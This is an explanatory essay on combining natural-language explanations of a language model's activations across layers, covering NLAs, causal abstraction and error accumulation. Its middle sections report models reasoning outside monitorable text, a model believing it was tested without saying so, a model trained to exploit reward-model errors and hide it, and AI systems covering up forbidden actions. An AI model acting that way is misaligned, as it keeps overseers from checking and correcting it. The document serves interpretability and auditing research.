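# Combining explanations of a language model's activations across layers

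## Layers, activations and the question of intermediate steps

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and produce their answers one word or fragment at a time. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are contained in billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these numbers, and the quantities a network computes as it runs, to work out how the network produces a given output.

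A language model computes its output in a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) for each fragment of the text, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that activations contain rich information about a computation, but people can't understand them as raw numbers. A translator is any method that produces words from an activation. Some translators return a ranked list of vocabulary entries, while others return a paragraph of description.

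Each translation covers one layer and one position in the text, but readers usually want to know how the model got from the question to the answer. The obvious approach is to arrange the translations from the first layer to the last and read them as successive steps. Such a sequence, called a chain here, can look very much like step-by-step reasoning, but whether it accurately describes the computation depends on what layers do.

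### One prompt through the layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The correct continuation is "8". To answer, a person would first work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The model's software first splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that make up the model's vocabulary. Common English words are mostly single tokens, so we can treat this prompt as eleven tokens in eleven positions, with "The" in the first and "is" in the last. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. This vector encodes little more than the token's identity, so the one for "is" would be the same whatever the prompt was about.

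From there, the vector at each position passes up through the layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that all layers read from and write to. Unless otherwise noted, "activation" here means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. A model with sixty layers would produce 660 activations on this prompt.

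A layer has two parts. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. It computes a query vector for the position that receives information, and a key vector and a value vector for each position that might supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value is passed to the receiving position. Position t draws on position s with a weight of softmax(qₜ · kₛ / √d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. A block contains many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. In the models behind today's chatbots, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The token "is" contains nothing about animals, so content from "legs" and "spins webs" can reach its position only through attention.

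The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. If the model does make a step from "spins webs" to "spider", an MLP block is a plausible place for it.

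Leaving out some rescaling of the vectors, Barez and colleagues write the whole process as repeated addition. If hₖ is the residual stream at some position after layer k, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and, for a model with n layers,

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The second line matters for anyone who reads translations in order. Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so something layer 20 wrote can still be there at layer 50 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. A word in the translation of layer 50 may therefore be left over from a much earlier layer. Within one pass through the model, no layer can use the result of a later one, so if the model does derive "8" from "spider", the layer that supplies "spider" must lie below the layer that uses it. This is a reason to read from the bottom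 layer to the top, but it does not guarantee that both steps happen at the same position. The model could derive "spider" at "webs", and attention could carry the result to "is" some layers later. A reader who looked only at "is" would then see "spider" appear without the step that produced it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the system selects "8", it appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The model itself converts a vector into words only after the last layer. A translator for layer 30 has to supply a conversion that the model never performs there, and translators differ mainly in how they do this.

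### Features as directions

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely mean anything, so most researchers look for meaning in directions. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on whether the model expresses it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this structure is a direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the given text. For example, the activation at "webs" might have a large component along a "spider" direction, mixed with components for "plural noun", "English text" and many other features. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents far more features than its vectors have dimensions. A 5,000-dimensional space has at most 5,000 directions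 at exact right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and their overlap does little harm as long as few features are active together. If this is right, a translator that returns ten words describes only some of the features in the vector.

Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues list representations that single directions describe badly, and researchers argued about superposition throughout autumn 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, contends that the field, himself included, misread the classic evidence, and that most individual neurons have an understandable function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also revisit the case for neurons, looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition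 in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the MLP neurons.

This dispute is mostly about neurons. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The residual stream has no equivalent. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same computation with different numbers in every vector. So even if individual neurons turn out to have clear meanings, translating residual stream vectors into words would still require a separate method.

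### What "spider" followed by "8" would show

Suppose a translator, run on the activations at each layer, gives "spider" at a middle layer and "8" at a late one. (Gurnee and colleagues did find "spider" in the middle layers with their own translator.) Would these two outputs show the model's reasoning?

Finding "spider" at one layer and "8" at a later one doesn't establish that the model identified the animal and then looked up its number of legs. Plenty of text mentions webs, legs and the number eight close together, so the model could have learned to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8". "Spider" would still appear, since a passage about webs makes a mention of spiders more likely, but no later layer would use it to produce the number. The two-step account would then be false even though the translator was right about both layers. The model could also use both routes in parallel, each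 contributing part of the final score for "8", in which case the two-step account would be true but incomplete.

The error might also come from the translator. Some translators are language models, and one that detects traces of "spins webs" in an activation can infer "spider" from its own knowledge, whether or not the model under study made that inference.

Another question is what the model might have answered instead. Some caterpillars also spin webs, so if a ranked list has "spider" first and "caterpillar" fourth, the model may have held the caterpillar as a possible alternative, which would have led to a different number of legs. But "caterpillar" may also be on the list only because it is close in meaning to "spider", and the list would look the same in both cases.

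Reading more activations will not distinguish these cases, so researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model is running and observing what happens to the output. The remaining evidence relies on four kinds of intervention.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv. An experimenter could steer towards "ant" at the middle layers and see whether the model gives a different number of legs.

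*Ablation* removes part of a model's computation. To ablate a direction v of length one, experimenters replace the activation h with h − (v · h)v, which has no component along v. They can also ablate a larger part, such as the whole output of an attention head, by setting it to zero or to its average value.

*Swapping* exchanges one concept for another. The experimenter measures how strongly "spider" and "ant" are present in the activation, swaps the two strengths, and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues call their version "patching in lens coordinates", a name that makes it easy to confuse with the next method.

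*Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run the model on "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", record the activation at "honey", and use it to replace the activation at "webs" in the original run. Patching doesn't require choosing a direction beforehand, but it copies everything else in the recorded activation along with the concept of interest.

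If the model gets the number of legs from its representation of the animal, then replacing "spider" with "ant" in that representation should change the answer from "8" to "6". If the answer stays "8", either the model reached it without using "spider", or the experimenter changed the wrong thing. An answer of "6" is much stronger evidence than an answer that merely gets worse, because a large enough change to an activation will spoil almost any output. Other researchers start with the model's components and trace how features affect one another, for example with attribution graphs, which map the estimated direct effects among features on a single prompt.

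### Reasoning that models do not write out

For some years, an easier way to see a model's intermediate steps was to read them. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and unlike a chain of translations, the model itself produces it. The writing is part of the reasoning, because a single pass through the layers has a fixed depth, and a model that has written "the animal is a spider" can start its next pass from that result. As long as hard problems needed many such passes, much of the reasoning had to go through text that developers could monitor.

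That dependence is weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) study two proxies for how well an overseer can monitor a model through its written reasoning: how capable the model is without written steps, and how far it can control what its written steps contain. They report that better base models and some architecture changes raise capability without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise control over the steps' content. They acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent.

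*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), a press article, described a dispute among safety researchers over signs that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned against a race toward models whose reasoning can't be monitored. In a 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

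At Anthropic, the same worry has changed what interpretability researchers work on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent. He would also use these methods to investigate incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out, since such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

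Audits raise the same kind of question as the spider example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe audits in which their translations indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An auditor who finds "this is a test" at a middle layer, followed by a well-behaved answer, will want to know whether the belief caused the good behaviour. If it did, the model may stop behaving well when it no longer believes it is being tested. Otherwise, the belief is real but doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

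## What it would mean for explanations to combine

To check whether what one text describes led to what a later text describes, an auditor needs to know how the two texts should relate to the layers between them.

### An exact definition

Choose one position in the text and two layers of the model, l and a later layer m. Let V be a translator that turns the activation at layer l, written hₗ, into a text z, and let R be a second model that turns a text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such pairs, which they call natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and trained V and R together so that R recovers as much of the activation as it can from V's text alone. Let F be the model's own layers from l to m, with the rest of the context fixed. Finally, let G be the inference of a reader, human or machine, who sees z and predicts a text z′ = G(z) for layer m. The explanations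 compose if

R(G(z)) ≈ F(R(z)).

The R on the left rebuilds an activation for layer m, and the R on the right rebuilds one for layer l. In practice these would be two separate models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train each NLA for a single layer.

We can draw this as a square with texts along the top and activations along the bottom. The earlier text z is at the top left and the later text z′ is at the top right. The reader's inference runs along the top edge, the model's layers run along the bottom edge, and R runs down both sides. There are two routes from z to the bottom right corner. A reader can infer the later text and then use R to rebuild the activation it describes, which goes across and then down. The route down and then across uses R to rebuild the activation from the earlier text, and an experimenter then runs the model's layers on it. In mathematics, a square commutes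 when both routes end at the same place, but this one only has to commute approximately.

In the spider example, z might be "a question about the number of legs of an animal that spins webs", and a reader might predict that the later layer's explanation is "a question about the number of legs of a spider". If R turns that prediction into roughly the vector that the layers produce from the vector rebuilt from z, the reader has followed one step of the computation.

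G is a prediction about the model, but on this prompt it is easy to confuse with a prediction about spiders, because the model gets the answer right and so would anyone who knows about spiders. Prompts on which the model makes a mistake are more informative, because a reader who relies on general knowledge will predict the wrong text.

The definition starts from z, so it doesn't test whether z is a good description. R could rebuild an activation from a text about ants, and the square might commute for that text even though the model never produced that activation on this prompt. For an account to be true, R(z) must also be close enough to hₗ that the layers in F don't magnify the remaining difference.

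Explanations can also satisfy both conditions without explaining anything, by quoting the prompt. In an NLA, R is a language model made from a copy of the lower layers of the model under study, so if z quotes the prompt, R can recompute the activation from the quotation. A reader who copies the quotation into z′ will be right at every layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an R trained on only the last twelve tokens of each text reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. An NLA that received the activations at twelve consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. The copying didn't seem to hurt that NLA's scores on other tests, but a copied phrase gives a reader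 nothing to reason from, and composition is only interesting if the texts describe intermediate states of the computation.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers already have a theory with this shape. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the starting point is a pair of causal models: the network M, with an enormous number of variables, and a small algorithm M*, whose variables people can understand. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

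τ(Solve(M under i)) = Solve(M* under ω(i)),

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take once the model has run. So one can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and the outcome has to be the same. In a chain of explanations, V plays the part of τ, and the reader's inference plays the part of the algorithm. The theory's main addition is the word "every": an algorithm that matches the network only on undisturbed runs does not qualify.

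Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". Given triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". An experimenter then runs the network on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, records the values of the neurons that stand for "the first pair matches", and copies them into the original run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to "true". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The accuracy is perfect in this example because they set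 the network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm. With three shapes and four places there are only 81 inputs, so they could check every combination, which nobody can do for a language model.

The theory is harder to apply to free text than to shapes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an explanation as a circuit together with a mapping from the circuit's states to the values of an algorithm's variables. "The first pair matches" is a variable with two values, but a paragraph of description has no fixed variables. One paragraph may mention the animal and the next only the style of the prose. Before testing whether paragraphs compose, an experimenter has to choose which claims to follow from layer to layer, such as the identity of the animal, and decide what counts as a change in each.

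The mapping can also be too flexible. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that, without the assumption that representations are linear, one can align any algorithm with any network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a small example in which a network holds the value 1/x where the explanation has x. If the translator between them can compute anything, it can convert one into the other, and the explanation passes every test even though the translator computed the reciprocal. If the translator can apply only linear maps, the tests reveal the mismatch. V and R in an NLA are whole language models with no such restriction, so they could do a lot of computation that a reader would attribute to the layers in between.

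For these and other reasons, passing the test of causal abstraction may not be enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and adds that a strict equality is hard to apply to partial or imperfect explanations. Geiger and colleagues provide a graded version, but its score depends on the measure of similarity and the distribution of interventions that the experimenter chooses.

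Palumbo and colleagues propose a fuller set of tests, using an abstraction map and a concretization map that correspond to V and R. They test whether the explanation predicts the model's next internal state, and whether the model still gives the same final answer when the explained state replaces the real one. They apply both tests to each step alone and to the whole series of steps from the input onwards.

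Palumbo and colleagues tried the tests on a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula can be true, with 99.76% accuracy. By their account, the first layer groups the formula into clauses, and the second tries out assignments of "true" and "false" using 34 neurons. They wrote two descriptions of those neurons, a simple one and a more complicated one based on decision trees. The simple description got the neurons' on/off pattern wrong on up to 31% of formulas, and the complicated one on up to 18%. But when they replaced the real pattern with the one each description predicted, the simple description changed the model's final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, and the complicated one on at most 1.3%. The simple description was less accurate about the neurons but better at preserving the output, so an experimenter who checked only final answers would have preferred it. They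 point out that interchange intervention accuracy has this weakness because it compares outputs and not internal states.

The meaning of "close" matters as well. Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' well-known account of a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. The account's description of the middle of the network matched perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues counted internal states with the same downstream effects as equal, but the error rate was 100% when they compared the states as numbers rounded to one decimal place.

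### Order, cause and rule

Someone who presents a chain may be making any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the contents appear in the stated order, such as "spider" at layer 30 and "8" at layer 50. Running a reliable translator at each layer is enough to support this claim. But the order may depend on how sensitive the translator is, since a concept can be present for several layers before the translator detects it. The translator may also stop detecting it at later layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single tool to detect features at every layer of the Pythia language models. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information, but for any one token they often found it active at a single layer.

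A stronger, causal claim is that, on this prompt, the model's representation of "spider" brought about "8". This implies that a different animal in that representation would have led to a different number, so testing the claim requires an intervention. But an intervention can leave the output unchanged even when the representation affects it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy network in which an input unit a affects the output both directly and through another unit. For some inputs, the negative direct effect cancels the positive indirect effect, so the total contribution of a is zero even though a is active and both paths are strong. If "spider" had two such effects on "8", removing it would change nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that "spider" played no part in producing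 "8".

The strongest claim is that a stated rule leads from one content to the next on new inputs too. For the spider prompt, the rule could be "the model identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs". This rule predicts that a representation of "bee" will come before "6" on the prompt about an animal that makes honey, and it makes similar predictions for animals nobody has tried yet. Gauderis and colleagues make a related distinction between asking why a model made one decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

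Correct predictions on new prompts are not enough to establish a rule claim. If the model takes a shortcut from the description straight to the number for every animal, as it might for the spider, the rule could predict every case correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. A rule claim therefore has to include the causal claim and hold under interventions. The definition of composition already requires this, because F runs on R(z), and z can be any text. An experimenter can write "ant" where V wrote "spider", rebuild the activation, and check whether the real layers produce what the reader predicts. The claim must also state which inputs the rule covers, since a rule that works for animals described by what they make may fail for animals described in a riddle.

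Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their method, NLAs, only describes what an activation encodes at one point and currently can't show how representations combine across layers. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to layer-by-layer analysis in general, arguing that applying one method to many layers and tracking how the contents change doesn't show how the steps combine to produce the output.

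Layers may also be the wrong units. As Gauderis and colleagues note, the boundaries between layers need not line up with meaningful steps of the computation. One step may take several layers, and a single layer may carry out parts of several steps. The definition allows for this by leaving the choice of l and m open, but a reader who assumes that each layer's text describes one step has made that choice without evidence.

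### Inputs from other positions

So far, the reader has had only the text z for one position. But between layers l and m, the attention blocks in F add information from earlier positions, so the activation at layer m depends on the whole context up to that point. Two prompts with different earlier words could produce the same z at the word "is" and still lead to different activations at layer m, in which case no inference from z alone can be right for both.

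The spider prompt could easily work this way, if the model identifies the animal at "webs" and not at "is". In a real case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later looked back at that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model drew on both the early result and the tool's output at the final answer, but more strongly on the early result. Someone who read only the explanations at the final answer's position, from the bottom layer to the top, would have seen 491 appear but could not have told where it came from.

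In the definition, "with the rest of the context fixed" means that these inputs don't change. This is harmless for a single position, since replacing the activation at "is" can't affect earlier positions. But the reader still can't see the inputs. The chain is closed, meaning each stage contains everything the next one needs, only if the reader has a text for every position up to the one in question. G then takes a whole row of texts as input.

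An NLA produces about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, so covering every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens for one layer, and as many again for each further layer in the chain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, even at a single layer. A readable chain therefore has to leave out most positions, and whoever builds it needs other evidence, such as attention patterns or attribution graphs, that the omitted positions don't matter.

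### Two illustrations of how errors add up

Even with the right positions, R(z) only approximates the real activation. The following calculations use made-up but plausible numbers to show how much the approximation error can matter.

*Illustration (a): comparing two layers.* Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length one. If activations at two layers are scaled this way and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cosine) = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the whole change that a reader would like to explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same formula for an NLA's reconstruction error.

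Now suppose that the NLA at each layer has an FVE of 0.7, the middle of the 0.6 to 0.8 range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, and that activations vary around their average by a mean squared distance of 0.8. Each reconstruction then has a mean squared error of (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24, which is already more than the squared distance between the two activations. We estimate the change by subtracting one reconstruction from the other. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the estimate has a mean squared error of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, which is 2.4 times the squared size of the change itself.

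The errors may well be correlated, because layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it. A feature that V fails to put into words at layer l will often still be there, and still be missing from the text, at layer m. If the correlation is ρ, the combined error is 0.48 × (1 − ρ), which falls below 0.2 once ρ exceeds about 0.58 and reaches 0.048 at ρ = 0.9. Two things would reduce the correlation. Separately trained NLAs have their own quirks, and V samples its words at random, so even two descriptions of the same activation will differ. Describing each activation twice would roughly show how much of the apparent change comes from sampling alone.

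Shared errors make the comparison more precise, but they can also mislead the reader. If both texts leave out the same feature, and the layers in between use that feature to produce a change, the reader will see the change but not its cause. If both texts contain the same false detail, it will look like a stable part of the computation.

Choosing layers that are further apart makes the change larger. At a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance is 1.0, about twice the independent error. But then F contains more layers, and the reader has to infer more of the computation at once. The problem may also be worse in larger models. In the Pythia family, Lawson and colleagues found that activations at adjacent layers were more similar in larger models. (They first subtracted the average activation at each layer, so their cosines are not directly comparable with the 0.9 here.) Another option is to translate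 the change between layers directly, which avoids the subtraction. Squared distance is also a crude measure, because it treats all directions alike. The difference between "8" and "6" may depend on a tiny component of the vector, which R may get right or wrong.

*Illustration (b).* Suppose a chain has four links, each link is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The whole chain is right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, and a chain of ten such links is right about 35% of the time. If the errors tend to occur together, for instance because some prompts are hard for the translator at every layer, the four-link chain could be right up to 90% of the time. If no two errors ever occur together, it is right 60% of the time.

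Vectors behave similarly. When exact commuting squares are placed side by side, the combined square also commutes, but approximate squares lose accuracy at each join. If the first step has an error of at most ε₁ and the second an error of at most ε₂, the error after both can be as large as ε₂ + Kε₁, where K is the largest factor by which the second group of layers can magnify a difference in its input. Palumbo and colleagues show that guarantees derived from single steps become meaningless over enough steps, so they test the whole series as well as its parts. For a chain of four independent links to be right 95% of the time, each link must be right about 98.7% of the time.

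## Turning one activation into text

The accuracy of a link in a chain depends first on the translator that produces the text at each end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed NLAs to turn one activation into a few short paragraphs without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for.

### The two halves of an NLA

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, starts from three copies of the same language model. One is the target, the model under study, which stays unchanged. The other two become what Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer (V) and the activation reconstructor (R).

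V's input is a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a special token where the vector belongs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to length one, multiply it by a constant, and use the result to replace the token's embedding, which is the vector V would normally receive for that token. V then generates text as usual until it has produced four or five short passages.

In the NLAs for openly available models, the constant makes the inserted vector much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't studied the reason carefully, but they suspect that a long vector passes through V's early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the deeper layers, whose weights can already handle vectors of this kind.

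R has only the target's first l layers, where l is the layer that the activation came from, and it never receives the original prompt or the activation. It takes V's text inside another fixed prompt, which presents the text as something to summarise. At the last token of that prompt, R's top layer holds a vector x, and the reconstruction is

ĥ = Wx + b,

where training sets the matrix W and the vector b. Mathematicians call this an affine map. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why R needs one. The vector x is the state of a model that has just read a description, while the activation is the state of a model partway through the original text. The two lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region onto the other.

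Dropping the upper layers makes R smaller than V. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection of trained NLAs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a verbalizer with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion.

### Training the pair

Training adjusts V and R together to make the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible:

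L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where z is a text that V samples for h, and E stands for the average over activations and texts. If h̄ is the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

Two FVE figures are comparable only if they use the same baseline. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the documentation for an NLA on a Gemma 4 model, warns that another common baseline would raise its FVE by about ten percentage points.

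Training R is ordinary regression, with the text as the input and the original activation as the target. A small change to one of R's weights changes the reconstruction slightly, so we can use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight. This doesn't work for V because its output is made of discrete words. A small change to one of V's weights makes some words slightly more likely, but it doesn't produce a slightly different text whose error we could measure.

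Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train V by reinforcement learning, which samples outputs from a model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score of a text z is −‖h − R(z)‖², so it is higher when R's reconstruction is closer to the activation h. For the open models they used an algorithm called GRPO, in which V writes a group of descriptions of the same activation, R rebuilds an activation from each, and the update favours the descriptions that scored better than the rest of the group. On the spider prompt, if R rebuilds the activation more accurately from "a question about the number of legs of an animal" than from "a question about an animal", V becomes more likely to mention legs. Both models learn from every batch, but R stays fixed during V's update.

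V and R could satisfy this objective just as well with a private code as with English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable in two ways.

A warm start trains V and R on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text cut off at random points and described the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, breaks off inside the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's description mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle and the unfinished name. V learns to produce such descriptions from the activation at the cut, and R learns to produce the activation from the description. Claude saw only the text, so its descriptions are guesses about the model's processing, and they bias what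 V writes later. The warm start alone gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The other is a penalty during reinforcement learning. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty grows as V's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, so training balances better reconstruction against keeping V's initial style.

From there, FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. People outside Anthropic get similar values with the same recipe. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a rise from 53% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 78% after 800 steps.

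### One layer at a time, and at what cost

Each of the three Claude NLAs works at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer affects what the explanations mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a model's answers during training. An NLA just before the model's midpoint produced texts about reward-model bias. Texts from NLAs two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits that resulted from the motive to exploit these errors, but not the motive itself.

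Automated auditors that had the earlier layer's NLA but no access to the model's training data identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports a rate of under 3% without NLAs. An auditor who had only the later layer would have seen the symptoms but not their common cause.

Reading more layers requires training more NLAs. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours for one layer, not counting the warm start, so a chain of ten layers would need about 5,760. The public tools don't yet support such chains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced free access to two of Anthropic's NLAs through the website Neuronpedia, one for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and one for layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. Visitors can compare positions within a text, but not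 layers.

### Whether better reconstruction means better explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations to test whether V's texts become more informative as FVE rises. In each, they knew beforehand what the activation should contain. For example, they checked whether the texts reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the context implies. Safety Sandbagging tests for the reason behind an assistant's answer, such as an ethical concern about the request. The hint evaluation, as *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes it, uses activations from a transcript of about thirty multiple-choice questions. A black square marks either the correct option in every question or an incorrect option in every question, and the explanation must indicate which.

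Scores rose during training on all five evaluations for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but still did best on four of the five evaluations, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing translators of different models. The scores don't show that these tasks require an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the whole transcript would probably do well on all of them.

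*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes tests that are harder to pass by reading the transcript. In these tests, the small model Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the era of a book, or the native language of a student who had written an essay in English. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than from the document itself. The explanations therefore contained information that the model had but did not report when asked. A stronger model may gain less, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone.

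The same work tracked twelve NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every evaluation improved steeply in the first 100 rounds. For most of the training, the NLAs kept improving at revealing a secret word, or a concept that the experimenters had injected into the model. But after the first 100 rounds they got worse at identifying the era of a book and at naming a plausible method by which the model had solved a maths problem without written working, even though reconstruction kept improving. One possible explanation is that V has limited space and fills it with details that help R, leaving out details that would help an auditor. The decline on the maths evaluation is a particular problem for chains, because that is the evaluation that tests for intermediate steps.

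Another of these tests involves a causal claim similar to the kind a chain makes. Qwen3-8B saw thirty questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When it chose the wrong option, the experimenters removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then had to work out the same thing from V's text. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of several changes to the training recipe helped. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. If so, training cannot make the explanation of a single activation sufficient to settle a question about causes.

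### Tests for a hidden code

Even when V writes fluent English, its text could carry information to R that no reader would notice, for instance in the order of paragraphs or the choice between two synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting V's texts before giving them to R. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

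Two other rewrites lowered FVE a lot. One removed claims that contradicted each other to make the text coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both remove information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a drop and don't regard it as clear evidence of a code. The tests rule out a code that depends mainly on wording, but they are weaker evidence against one that depends on content. If V always mentioned a white jacket when the activation had some unrelated property, "white jacket" would survive both paraphrase and translation, and R could still use it.

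A reconstructor that never trained with V would not have learned such a convention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each explanation with both an independent reconstructor and the one trained with V.

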